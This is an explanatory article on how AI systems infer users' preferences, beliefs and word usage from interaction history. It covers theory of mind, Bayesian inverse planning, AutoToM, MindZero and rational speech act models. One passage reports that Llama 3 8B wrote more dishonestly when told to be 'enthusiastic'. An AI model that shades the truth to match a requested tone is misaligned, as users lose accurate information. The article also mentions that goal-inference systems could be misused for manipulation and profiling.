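# How AI Systems Infer a User's Preferences, Interpretations and Mental States from Interaction History

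## What it means for a machine to model a user's mind

User modelling is the branch of computing that tries to infer what a person is like from how they use a system. Online shops, tutoring programs and in-car services did this well before today's AI assistants. An assistant built on a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) has a richer record of the user, because people tell it what they are working on, object to its answers and rewrite them. That record is the user's *interaction history*. Whatever the system stores or computes about the user, in any form, is its *user model*.

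Suppose two people send an AI system the same report and the same request, "make it shorter". Ana edits a newsletter and wants fewer words without losing any facts. Ben has to read the report aloud in a meeting and wants three sentences. Because their messages are identical, the system can only tell them apart from their history. Ana has rejected summaries that dropped a figure, and Ben has cut his last four drafts to a paragraph. To serve both, the system must infer how much to cut, what can be cut, and what the shorter version is for. A model without this history has to pick one interpretation. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) observes that language models often do this without telling the user, and presents a way to train them to list the possible interpretations instead, with an answer to each. This avoids a wrong guess, but Ben then has to read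 Ana's answer as well as his own.

Having the interaction history is not enough either. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had people edit machine-written summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit either children watching television or busy managers. In one version of the task, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote down what the editor seemed to prefer after each edit and used its notes for the next summary. It correctly noted that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries did not get shorter. The note contained no lengths, so the model had no target length, and the notes in general included very little about which parts people had removed or why.

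### Theory of mind

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and because a system of inferences about them yields predictions. In their experiment, a chimpanzee named Sarah watched videotapes of a human actor trying to reach some bananas. The trainer froze the tape and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly 21 times out of 24. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she credited the actor with a purpose (he wants the bananas) and with knowledge (he knows how to reach them).

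They also considered two rival explanations. Sarah might have completed a familiar sequence by association. Or she might have picked what she would do herself, in which case she credited the actor with a purpose but not with beliefs of his own.

Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, points out that most user models, even sophisticated ones, infer traits from observed behaviour by correlation and leave out the mental states that produced the behaviour. Correlation may be enough in familiar situations, as Premack and Woodruff granted for animals and people, but new situations are harder. From Ben's habit of cutting reports to a paragraph, a system can predict that he will cut the next report, but not whether he would want a eulogy cut to a paragraph, because that depends on why he cuts reports.

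The usual way to find out whether a child attributes beliefs to other people, and not just wants, is the *false-belief test*, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. The child hears that Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and leaves, and that someone moves it while he is away. The experimenter then asks where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, even though the chocolate is no longer there. Younger children name the place where the chocolate is now. At some point in the preschool years, children go from consistently wrong to consistently right, in every part of the world where researchers have tried the test. Maxi's belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could pass by reporting where the chocolate was, without considering what Maxi believed.

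Assistants face the same situation. Suppose a colleague cuts Ana's report from four pages to two. Ana has not opened the file since, so when she writes "make it shorter", she is thinking of the four-page version. A system that tracks the file but not what Ana has seen will cut the two pages to one.

### Preferences, beliefs and interpretive tendencies

When a user asks for a shorter report, the system has three things to infer. *Preferences* are what the user wants, such as a text that keeps its facts. *Beliefs* are what the user takes to be true, such as that the report runs to four pages. *Interpretive tendencies* are stable habits in how a person uses and reads words. For example, Ana uses "shorter" to mean cut by a tenth, while Ben uses it to mean cut by nine tenths.

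A system that treats these alike will misuse its history, because they go out of date at different rates. Preferences about AI behaviour seem to last. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had written a short statement two years earlier of how they wanted an AI to behave. Of these, 92% agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, although nearly half edited it, usually slightly. Ana's belief about her report, by contrast, changes as soon as she opens the file, so an old record is decent evidence of what she likes but not of what she currently thinks.

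Interpretive tendencies present a further complication because the model has its own. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) compared how a word changes a model's output with how people expect it to. Instructing Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, to be "enthusiastic" made its writing more dishonest 97% of the time. To establish common usage, three annotators judged each pair of words, and a pair counted only if all three agreed. This is a sensible way to find faults in a model, but it excludes the words on which people differ, which are the ones where knowing the individual user would help.

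### Bayes' rule

One piece of behaviour usually fits several states of mind. Gena's example is hesitation, which can come from uncertainty, anxiety or avoidance. *Bayes' rule* is the standard arithmetic for weighing such rival explanations. Take how plausible each explanation was beforehand, multiply by how likely the observed behaviour would be if that explanation were true, and divide by the total so that the results add up to one. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

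P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) · P(h′)

The sum runs over all hypotheses h′ under consideration. P(h) is the *prior*, P(d | h) the *likelihood* and P(h | d) the *posterior*.

Gena describes a robot that helps an elderly person with a daily routine. At the usual time the person does not mention their medication and hesitates slightly. Perhaps they believe they have already taken it, perhaps they have forgotten or are unsure, or perhaps they are avoiding the subject. Gena attaches no figures to these, but some invented ones show how the rule works:

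| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of silence and hesitation | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it is already taken | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Has forgotten or is unsure | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Is avoiding the subject | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The robot's leading guess has changed, but its probability is only one half, so the robot has good reason to ask before acting on it, as it does in Gena's example. The reply is new data, and the posterior from this round becomes the prior for the next, which is how a long history produces a confident estimate. Mistakes accumulate in the same way. If the robot treats hesitation as stronger evidence than it is, ten hesitations will leave it nearly certain and possibly wrong. Gena lists over-interpretation and unwarranted confidence among the risks of the approach.

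Most of the difficulty is in the likelihoods, because they require an account of how wants and beliefs lead to actions. In an experiment with a student choosing among food trucks, the likelihoods come from the assumption that people mostly do what makes sense given what they want and believe.

### Four forms of user model

The simplest user model is the *raw log*, in which the system keeps the interaction history and shows it to the model again. One of Gröner and Chiou's methods placed the last five summaries and their edited versions in the prompt, without stating any preferences. A log needs no preparation, but using it takes a lot of computation because the model has to process it again each time, and *CURP* (2026) notes that methods of this kind often struggle with noisy signals at scale. A system can instead store the log elsewhere and retrieve only the relevant entries. *IntPro* (2026)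 argues for deciding case by case whether to retrieve anything, because how much retrieval helps varies with the request. Users can read the log, but it doesn't show what the system concluded from it.

A *written profile* states conclusions about the user in sentences such as "prefers brief, informal answers". ChatGPT's memory consists largely of such notes. This is the easiest form for a user to read and correct, but the summary leaves out details, such as the lengths missing from GPT-4o's notes. It is also difficult to train a model to write good profiles. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* that a person can be described accurately in many ways, so there is no single correct profile to train towards. They instead have a model write several profiles of a shopper and reward those that best predict the shopper's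 next purchase.

A *short list of numbers* takes less computation to use than a written profile, but the user can't read it. Kirk and colleagues trained one for each participant from the ratings that person had given to AI answers in 2023. The numbers determine how much of each shared component goes into a mixture, which enters the model as the equivalent of ten tokens (words or parts of words). Written profiles of the same people, which included demographic details, averaged 581 tokens. When the participants returned and talked to the models without knowing which was which, they rated the version with learned numbers 65 out of 100 on average and the version with the written profile 59.

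That comparison is somewhat unfair to the written profiles. The models that used them gave shorter replies, and people favoured longer ones. They were also small models, and Kirk and colleagues expect profiles to work better with the strongest ones. A bigger problem for personalisation in general is that a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings, with no user model, came within 1.5 points of the individualised one, so most of the gain came from learning what people like in general rather than what each user likes.

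The last form is a *pattern inside a neural network*. While a language model processes a conversation, its internal activations can encode information about the user that it was never asked to record. This takes no extra storage, but reading the pattern requires access to the model's internals and a specially trained detector, so an ordinary user cannot inspect it and may not know it exists. Developers can also build such a pattern deliberately by adjusting a model's parameters for each user, which *CURP* describes as requiring more computation. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study found methods that infer things without asking less acceptable (an average of 52.5 out of 100) than methods that rely on what users say or rate (74.2).

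### Three ways of checking a user model

Researchers cannot compare a user model directly with the mind it describes, so they use stand-ins, the most obvious of which is the user's own verdict. But people's verdicts are not entirely consistent. Kirk and colleagues had each participant both rate and rank the same four conversations, and the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. A user model that reproduced someone's ratings perfectly would therefore still miss their declared favourite in almost a third of cases. Verdicts also reflect things other than fit, such as length. Every extra 100 characters in a model's opening reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57.

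Testing a system against *later behaviour* avoids the need to ask the user. Tan and colleagues hide a shopper's latest purchase and test whether their system can pick it out from 99 random alternatives. But what people do can differ from what they say they prefer. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the model that a participant turned to first, or wrote to most, matched the one they said they preferred only about 30–39% of the time, compared with roughly 25% by chance. Interpreting behaviour also requires inferring what the user thinks, which is the original problem. An editor who leaves a summary untouched may be satisfied or may be tired. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 participants who left the first summary unchanged, assuming that a first summary always needs work.

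Researchers can also study a *simulated user*, a language model playing the part of a person, whose preferences they know because they wrote the profile. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, gave GPT-4 hidden preferences that varied with the kind of document and had it edit an assistant's drafts. They measured how much it edited and how accurately the assistant inferred the preferences. Simulated users tend to have simple profiles. One in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) consists of little more than a dislike of emojis and icons.

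Real people have proved harder to learn from than simulated ones. Gröner and Chiou ran their summary task with simulated editors and with 30 real people. With the simulated editors, both methods of learning from edits needed only one edit to beat a system that learned nothing. With real people, the method that reused past edits did not improve over time. The note-taking method did, but among only eight people, who all seemed just to be deleting sentences, and Gröner and Chiou did not trust the result. They concluded from the human data that neither method was worthwhile, the opposite of what the simulation had indicated. The experiment was small, but larger ones also point to difficulty with individuals. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using that person's own profile. Averaged over everyone, the simulated users came close to the human ranking of the four models.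 But they identified a given person's favourite only 40.1% of the time when they saw that person's real conversations, and 32.3% of the time when they held conversations of their own.

Stronger models are not reliably better at simulating users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks and scored how closely each simulator resembled the human customers. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its score. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to one another, and they seldom objected when the assistant made a mistake. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's measured success rate varied by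 up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, which is a reason to distrust them most when the goal is to infer how someone uses words.

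## Inferring beliefs and desires from a walk to lunch

*Inverse planning* gets the likelihoods for Bayes' rule by assuming that people act sensibly. It works out what a sensible person with a given goal and belief would do, then compares that with what the person did. A closer match makes that goal and belief a better explanation of the person's actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as a model of how people understand each other's actions. To test whether the model could infer beliefs and preferences at once, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a student looking for lunch.

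### The campus and the paths

Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, visit the student's campus. The campus has only two parking spots for them, so at most two trucks come on any day, and a spot can stay empty. The map is a small grid seen from above. When the student leaves his office, he can see the near spot, in the southwest corner. The far spot is in the northeast corner, behind a building that blocks his path and view.

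In one animation the Korean truck is in the near spot. The student walks past it and around the building, where he sees the Lebanese truck. He pauses, then goes back to the Korean truck. Participants judged that his favourite was the Mexican truck, which was not on campus, and that he had expected to find it behind the building. He must have hoped for something better than Korean food, because he walked past it, and it was not Lebanese food, because he found that and left. An observer who inferred his favourite from his final choice would have said Korean.

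Baker and colleagues generated 78 of these scenarios by varying which trucks were present, the layout of the buildings, the starting point and the path. In some, the student goes straight to the near truck. In others, he checks the far spot and then either stays there or turns back. In still others, the animation stops just as he comes round the corner. After each scenario, 16 people from a participant pool at MIT rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

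The experiment provides limited evidence about AI assistants for two reasons. First, the student had a new name and colour each time so that participants would not carry over what they had learned about him. Every inference therefore came from a single walk, with no interaction history. Second, the student was a triangle on a screen with no real preferences, so the experiment measured whether the model agreed with human observers, who can be mistaken, and not whether its inferences were correct.

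### From beliefs and desires to actions

The model starts with a planner, which predicts what the student will do given particular beliefs and desires (the study's word for preferences). In the planner, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs about the trucks by Bayes' rule, and chooses the route with the highest expected value, which is the value of the meal he expects to get minus a small penalty for every step.

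Suppose a Mexican meal is worth 10 to him and a Korean one 6. Walking to the Korean truck costs 1, so going there directly is worth 5. Walking around the building costs 3, and if the Mexican truck isn't there he has to come back, for a total cost of 5. If *p* is his probability that the Mexican truck is there, the value of going to look is

p × (10 − 3) + (1 − p) × (6 − 5) = 6p + 1

This exceeds 5 only when *p* is above two thirds. With the same preference for Mexican food, he will therefore walk in different directions depending on what he believes.

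A perfect planner would always take the better option, and a single misstep would then rule out the correct explanation. The model avoids this with *noisy rationality*, the assumption that people usually, but not always, choose what serves their goals best:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

β sets how reliably the student picks the better option. If he is 90% sure that the Mexican truck is there, going to look is worth 6.4 and the Korean truck is worth 5. He chooses at random when β is 0, goes to look 80% of the time when β is 1, and goes more than 98% of the time when β is 3. Under this rule, people often pick the worse option when the two are close in value, but rarely when one is much better. Baker and colleagues chose β to fit their participants' ratings, and the best fit was 2.5 on the model's own scale of values.

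The last step runs the planner in reverse. The computer goes through a grid of possible beliefs and desires, asks the planner how likely the observed path would be under each combination, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

Because the calculation covers beliefs and desires together, evidence about one changes the estimate of the other.

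### How ignoring beliefs overstates preferences

A simpler case shows why beliefs and desires have to be inferred together. The student walks out, sees the Korean truck and buys lunch there at once. Before this, he was equally likely to prefer Korean or Mexican food. Someone who prefers Korean food would buy from the Korean truck at once with probability 0.9. Someone who prefers Mexican food would do so with probability 0.1 if he thinks the Mexican truck is behind the building, and with probability 0.9 if he thinks it isn't.

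If the student certainly thinks the Mexican truck is there, the probability that he prefers Korean food is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. Now suppose there is a 0.4 chance that he thinks it is absent, whichever food he prefers:

| Prefers | Thinks the Mexican truck is | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | there | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Korean | absent | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
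| Mexican | there | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mexican | absent | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The probability that he prefers Korean food (the sum of the first two rows) falls to 0.68. A system that ignored his beliefs would have been far too confident about his tastes. The purchase also raises, from 0.40 to 0.55, the probability that he thought the Mexican truck was absent.

A longer history does not necessarily correct the error. Suppose the student buys Korean food three days in a row. A system that assumes he knows about the Mexican truck will assign a probability of 0.999 to his preferring Korean. But if he has a settled belief that the Mexican truck never comes, he will buy Korean every day whichever food he prefers. Allowing for a 0.4 chance that he holds this belief, the correct probability after three days is 0.71, and more Korean lunches will not change it. Similarly, someone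 who always accepts an assistant's default format may like it, or may not know that there are others. The system needs a different kind of evidence to distinguish these cases, such as what the user picks after seeing the alternatives.

### How well the model matched human judgments

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three alternatives. One assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are. Another assumed that he doesn't care how far he walks. The third predicted ratings from motion cues, such as how far the student moved towards each truck, without modelling planning or mental states. It used ten weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The last column comes from a second experiment with hidden food carts.

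| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving beliefs out of the model also made its estimates of desires worse, as in the lunch calculation. If the student already knows what is behind the building, he has no good reason to walk there and back. The effort of walking matters too, because walking past a truck is informative only if the student would rather avoid the extra distance.

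For beliefs, the full model did little better than the motion-cue model at predicting people's judgments (0.78 against 0.77), though the cue model's predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation inside each. From the first experiment alone, one could argue that people judge a walker's beliefs from simple associations.

The second experiment makes that harder to maintain. Baker and colleagues told 176 people that an agent preferred an Afghan food cart to a Burmese one, and the Burmese one to a Colombian one. The Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. Participants saw only the agent's path through the halls and had to work out which cart was in each. In one scenario, the agent looks into the north hall, walks to the west hall, then returns to the north and eats there without ever checking the east. Participants overwhelmingly placed the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghan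 cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. Only this arrangement explains the path. The agent must have found the Afghan cart closed in the west, because he would have checked the east if a cart he liked better than the north one could still have been there. The motion-cue model did much worse here, even with 48 newly fitted weights. An assistant could reason the same way about things it can't see. If a programmer reads an error log and immediately undoes her last change, the log probably showed that the change caused the error.

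The 73 scenarios that Baker and colleagues analysed fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and turns back", and participants' ratings of desires hardly varied within a type. The model predicted some variation within types, based on small differences in layout, but these predictions had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.07 after accounting for type). The model's 0.91 correlation for desires therefore mostly reflects its success in predicting average ratings for the seven types. Its finer predictions were somewhat better for beliefs, with a correlation of 0.28.

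### People who plan badly

The analysis excludes the five scenarios in which the student walked in a way no rational student would. This is reasonable in a study of how people interpret rational behaviour, but it means the correlations provide no evidence about how to interpret people who act irrationally, and an assistant will have many such users.

There is plenty of evidence that people do not plan as the model assumes. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman offered people a choice between two programmes to fight a disease. Most chose the safe programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Inverse planning would infer that the two groups had opposite attitudes to risk. Baker and colleagues acknowledge such findings and suggest that people may plan well when walking to food, an ancient problem in which the effort involved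 is obvious, and less well elsewhere. They add that people may overestimate how rational they and others are. If so, a system that perfectly reproduces human judgments will also reproduce this mistake.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists limited information, limited mental capacity and lack of time as reasons why behaviour does not fully reveal mental states. The food-truck model accounts for limited information, since its student can be ignorant or mistaken. Noisy rationality represents the other two poorly. It treats errors as random slips that become rare when the stakes are high, but many real errors are systematic, such as a mistake someone repeats every day out of habit.

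One remedy is to include the bad planning in the model. Suppose the student who certainly thinks the Mexican truck is there goes to the Korean truck out of habit on 30% of days, whatever he would enjoy most. If he prefers Mexican food, the chance that he buys Korean food at once rises from 0.1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. If he prefers Korean food, it rises from 0.9 to 0.93. When he does buy Korean food at once, the probability that he prefers it is therefore 0.72, compared with 0.90 without the habit. Another kind of bad planner looks only a few steps ahead, and might never walk behind the building, however much he wanted what was there. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a similar model of an agent that plans a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again, so that a failed attempt can still reveal the goal.

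These models are more realistic but harder to use. Each planning flaw they allow for is another possible explanation for the same behaviour, so the system becomes less certain about the person's preferences unless it has other evidence of how they plan. There is a proof that preferences cannot be determined from behaviour without assumptions about how the person plans.

### Using a language model to supply the hypotheses

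Two practical obstacles make it hard to extend the food-truck model to real users. First, Baker and colleagues listed every possible belief and desire by hand. This is feasible with three trucks and two parking spots, but nobody can list in advance everything that Ana might mean by "make it shorter". Second, the system has to work out a plan for every combination of beliefs and desires, and do it again whenever the person acts. Finding the best plan under uncertainty is computationally intractable in general, although good approximations exist for some problems.

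Training a neural network to infer goals directly from behaviour avoids the planning, but can take millions of examples. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Jara-Ettinger that one such network, ToMnet, needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby learning this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first obstacle by using a language model to generate the hypotheses. AutoToM takes a written story and a question about what a character wants or believes. The language model extracts the events and selects the mental states that might be relevant, starting with as few as possible. It proposes a few possible values for each mental state, then estimates how likely each step is: that the character saw something, came to believe it, and would act as they did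 given that belief and a goal. The program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or goes back one more event in the story, then repeats the calculation.

In one of the test stories, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them for a customer. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model covers only what she might have seen and believed, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she does. When the program adds her goal, a beautiful bouquet, and her action, the probability rises to 0.97, because someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet and knew about the damage would not use those roses.

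The stopping rule is a weakness. AutoToM scores each model of the character by how certain its answer is, minus a small penalty for each mental state. With two possible answers and three mental states, it accepts any answer with a probability above about 0.67, so the 0.68 for Korean food would just pass. The score also rewards confidence rather than accuracy, and a false assumption can make a wrong answer look certain. AutoToM wrongly concluded that Kofi, a chef, believed his soup contained tomato paste, because it assumed he had seen an apprentice replace his peanut butter with the paste. Since the intermediate steps are in plain language, a person could find the faulty assumption and correct it.

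Across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM answered 82.4% correctly using GPT-4o, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. Accuracy improved most, from 44% to 83%, on the set about a person looking for things in an apartment. On those questions, AutoToM was right more often about the person's beliefs (97%) than about their goals (69%). AutoToM chooses which events to consider, and its accuracy fell to 69.1% when it used only the latest event and to 77.9% when it used all of them. Using all of them also took nearly twice as many calls to the language model. This is a reason for an assistant with months of interaction history to select from the record instead of processing all of it.

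Zhang, Jin and colleagues also tested AutoToM on the food-truck task, with one scenario of each type rewritten as text. Its answers correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs. The original model, averaged over the same seven types, reached 0.97 and 0.91. The general-purpose system therefore came fairly close to one designed for the task, though it relied on human-written captions and an instruction to the language model to assume that the student was approximately rational. The method still makes an assumption about planning, which now depends on the language model's judgment of what is reasonable.

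### Training a model to infer goals in one step

AutoToM does less about the second obstacle. It makes about 27 calls to a language model per question, which is slow for a helper that has to keep up with someone working. In a simulated apartment, a helper using AutoToM's guesses sped up household tasks by 27.7%, but that figure measures simulation steps, not computing time.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, move the expensive calculation into training. A small language model watches someone act and proposes several possible goals, with a probability for each. A separate planner or a larger language model then judges how well each goal explains the actions, and the small model receives a reward. After training it no longer needs the judge, and it produces its guesses in a single pass. If *mᵢ* is a hypothesis about the person's mental state and *qᵢ* the probability that the model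 gives it, the reward is

R = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The first sum is high when the model puts its probability on hypotheses that are plausible beforehand and explain the actions well. The second part rewards it for spreading its probability over several hypotheses.

The lunch example shows why a model can learn to infer what a person was really thinking without being told the answer. With a 0.4 chance that the student thinks the Mexican truck is absent, prior times likelihood is 0.45 for preferring Korean food and 0.21 for preferring Mexican. A model that assigns all the probability to Korean receives a reward of −0.80, and one that splits it evenly receives −0.49. The highest possible reward, −0.42, goes to a model that answers 0.68 and 0.32, the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Without the second part of the formula, the model would do best by assigning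 all the probability to Korean.

MindZero's results are consistent with this. It sped up household tasks in the simulated apartment by 19.1%, but removing the reward for spreading probability across hypotheses cut the gain to 5.2%. Allowing only one hypothesis cut it to 10.3%, because the helper committed too early. Removing the check on prior plausibility cut it only to 17.0%, but exposed a loophole. A goal that includes every object in the apartment explains whatever the person picks up, so it earns a high likelihood without narrowing down what the person wants.

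Training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 37.7% to 95.0% on two-option questions about which coloured blocks someone intends to put together. AutoToM reached 49.3% with the same model while using nearly a hundred times as much computation, although it worked from text descriptions instead of pictures. Guessing would score 50%, so the untrained model must have been making a systematic error, and correcting it may account for part of the improvement. The two systems were closer on household questions, where the best MindZero model scored 77.8% and AutoToM scored 80.2% with Gemini-3-Flash, a much more capable Google model that scored 67.2% on its own.

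In these tests of assistance, the "person" was a computer program that planned towards a goal. The one in the block-moving game followed the noisy-rationality formula, with some random moves added, so its behaviour largely matched the assumption about people built into the training judge. The comparison also favoured MindZero because its instructions stated that the person always picks up the nearer block first, and the untrained models were not given this information. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup in the game because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept switching direction.

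A study with 12 students at Johns Hopkins University is therefore more informative. The students did four household tasks in the simulated apartment, with and without a helper. The table shows how much faster they worked with each helper than alone, next to the results with simulated people.

| Model that guesses the goal | Speedup, simulated people | Speedup, real people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 2.6% |
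| Qwen3-4B, trained with MindZero | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |

The training helped with real people as much as with simulated ones, which is encouraging because other findings from simulated users have held up badly. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant, but four tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good. The untrained model's wrong guesses made people slower on two of the four tasks, by 18.5% on one of them.

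Even here the range of hypotheses was narrow. The instructions gave the model five kinds of task, such as setting a table or filling a dishwasher, and a fixed list of objects. The model inferred the person's goals but not their beliefs. A request like Ben's comes with no such list. Extending the method to ordinary computer use would require a way to estimate how likely someone is to type a given message if they want a given thing. Nobody would have to report what they were thinking, which makes the method easy to apply to any record of behaviour. Zhang, Lu and colleagues warn that systems of this kind could be used for manipulation, surveillance and unwanted profiling.

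## Learning how one person uses words

People use words differently, which is one reason it is hard to estimate how likely someone is to type a given message. Two colleagues may think a delivery is equally likely to arrive on Friday, yet one writes that it "might" arrive and the other that it "probably" will. Words for probability are convenient for studying how people interpret words, because an experimenter can set the true probability and see which word people expect.

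### "Might" and "probably"

*I know what you're probably going to say* (Schuster and Degen, 2020) uses a gumball machine to study how people learn one speaker's use of words. A child who can't see into the machine asks for a blue gumball. An adult who can see into it answers "You might get a blue one", "You'll probably get a blue one" or something similar. The share of blue gumballs in the machine is the true probability of getting one.

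They first measured what people expect of a speaker they know nothing about. They showed a total of 420 people gumball machines with different mixtures and asked them to divide 100 points among two possible answers and "something else", according to how likely the adult was to give each. When the two answers were "might" and "probably", people on average rated them equally likely when about 60% of the gumballs were blue. This threshold varied from person to person. One expected "probably" only above 75%, and another expected it just above 50%. Ratings also depended on the alternative. "Might" seemed a natural way to describe a 75% chance when the other option was a flat "You'll get a blue one", but not when it was "probably".

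A second experiment tested whether people adjust to a particular speaker. Each of 80 new participants watched 20 short videos of one person, who was either cautious or confident:

| Speaker | "Might" | "Probably" | "You'll get one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | at 60% (10 videos) | at 90% (5 videos) | at 100% (5 videos) |
| Confident | at 25% (5 videos) | at 60% (10 videos) | at 100% (5 videos) |

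Participants then rated what this speaker would say about other machines. Those who had watched the cautious speaker expected "might" over a wider range of probabilities, including ones they had never heard the speaker describe. At 60% they favoured "might", while the other group favoured "probably".

Participants may only have learned that the cautious speaker likes the word "might", since that speaker said it twice as often as "probably". To test this, Schuster and Degen repeated the experiment with another 80 people and added videos so that each speaker used each word ten times. They still found a difference, but it was smaller.

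The final experiment is closest to an assistant's problem because it tested interpretation. After watching the videos, 80 people heard the same speaker say "might" or "probably" and distributed ten coins among nine machines to show which one they thought the speaker was looking at. For both words, people who had watched the cautious speaker put their coins on machines with more gumballs of the right colour.

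The participants saw the gumballs, so each video paired a word with the exact quantity it described. Assistants usually lack this advantage. When Ben writes "make it shorter", the system has the word but not the length he has in mind, and it learns the length only if he edits the result or complains. The speakers were also perfectly consistent, which few users are.

### Rational speech act models

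Speakers can differ in what a word means to them and in how readily they use it. For example, two people might both understand "probably" to mean a chance above 75% and "almost certainly" to mean a chance above 95%. If the first says it will probably snow, the chance is likely to be between 75% and 95%, because above that she would have said "almost certainly". The second person dislikes saying "almost certainly", so when he says "probably", the chance could be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

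*Rational speech act models* represent both differences. They apply inverse planning to speech, on the assumption that a speaker picks words that will give a listener the right idea without too much effort. In Schuster and Degen's version, each expression *u* has a threshold *t*, and is true when the chance *x* of getting the right colour exceeds it:

L₀(x | u) ∝ P(x) if x > t(u), and 0 otherwise

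S₁(u | x) ∝ exp(λ × [log L₀(x | u) − cost(u)])

L₁(x | u) ∝ P(x) × S₁(u | x)

L₀ is an imaginary listener who takes words literally. When this listener hears "probably", they rule out every chance below the word's threshold and treat the rest as before. S₁ is the speaker, who prefers expressions that would lead the literal listener towards the truth and avoids those they are reluctant to use, for whatever reason. The speaker doesn't always choose the better expression, and λ sets how reliably they do. L₁ is the real listener, who applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice.

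A small calculation shows why 20 videos are enough. Suppose the threshold for "might" is 10% and all chances are equally likely beforehand. If a speaker's threshold for "probably" is 50%, both words are true at 60%, but "probably" is 1.8 times as informative because it narrows the range to half the scale and "might" only to nine tenths. With λ at 2 (Schuster and Degen's fitted value was 2.2) and no other reason to prefer either word, this speaker says "probably" 76% of the time and "might" 24%. A speaker whose threshold is 70% can't truthfully say "probably" at 60% and always says "might". A listener who at first considers the two speakers equally likely gives the higher threshold a probability of 0.81 after hearing "might" once at 60%, and 0.99 after hearing it three times.

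A strong dislike of the word "probably" would also explain those three sentences. The videos at 90% help distinguish the explanations, because someone who disliked the word would avoid it there too, but the cautious speaker uses it.

To find out what people learn, Schuster and Degen simulated listeners who update only the costs, only the thresholds, both, or neither. The table gives the share of variation in people's average ratings that each version accounted for.

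| What the listener updates | Expected words | Expected words, equal counts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Costs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Thresholds | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

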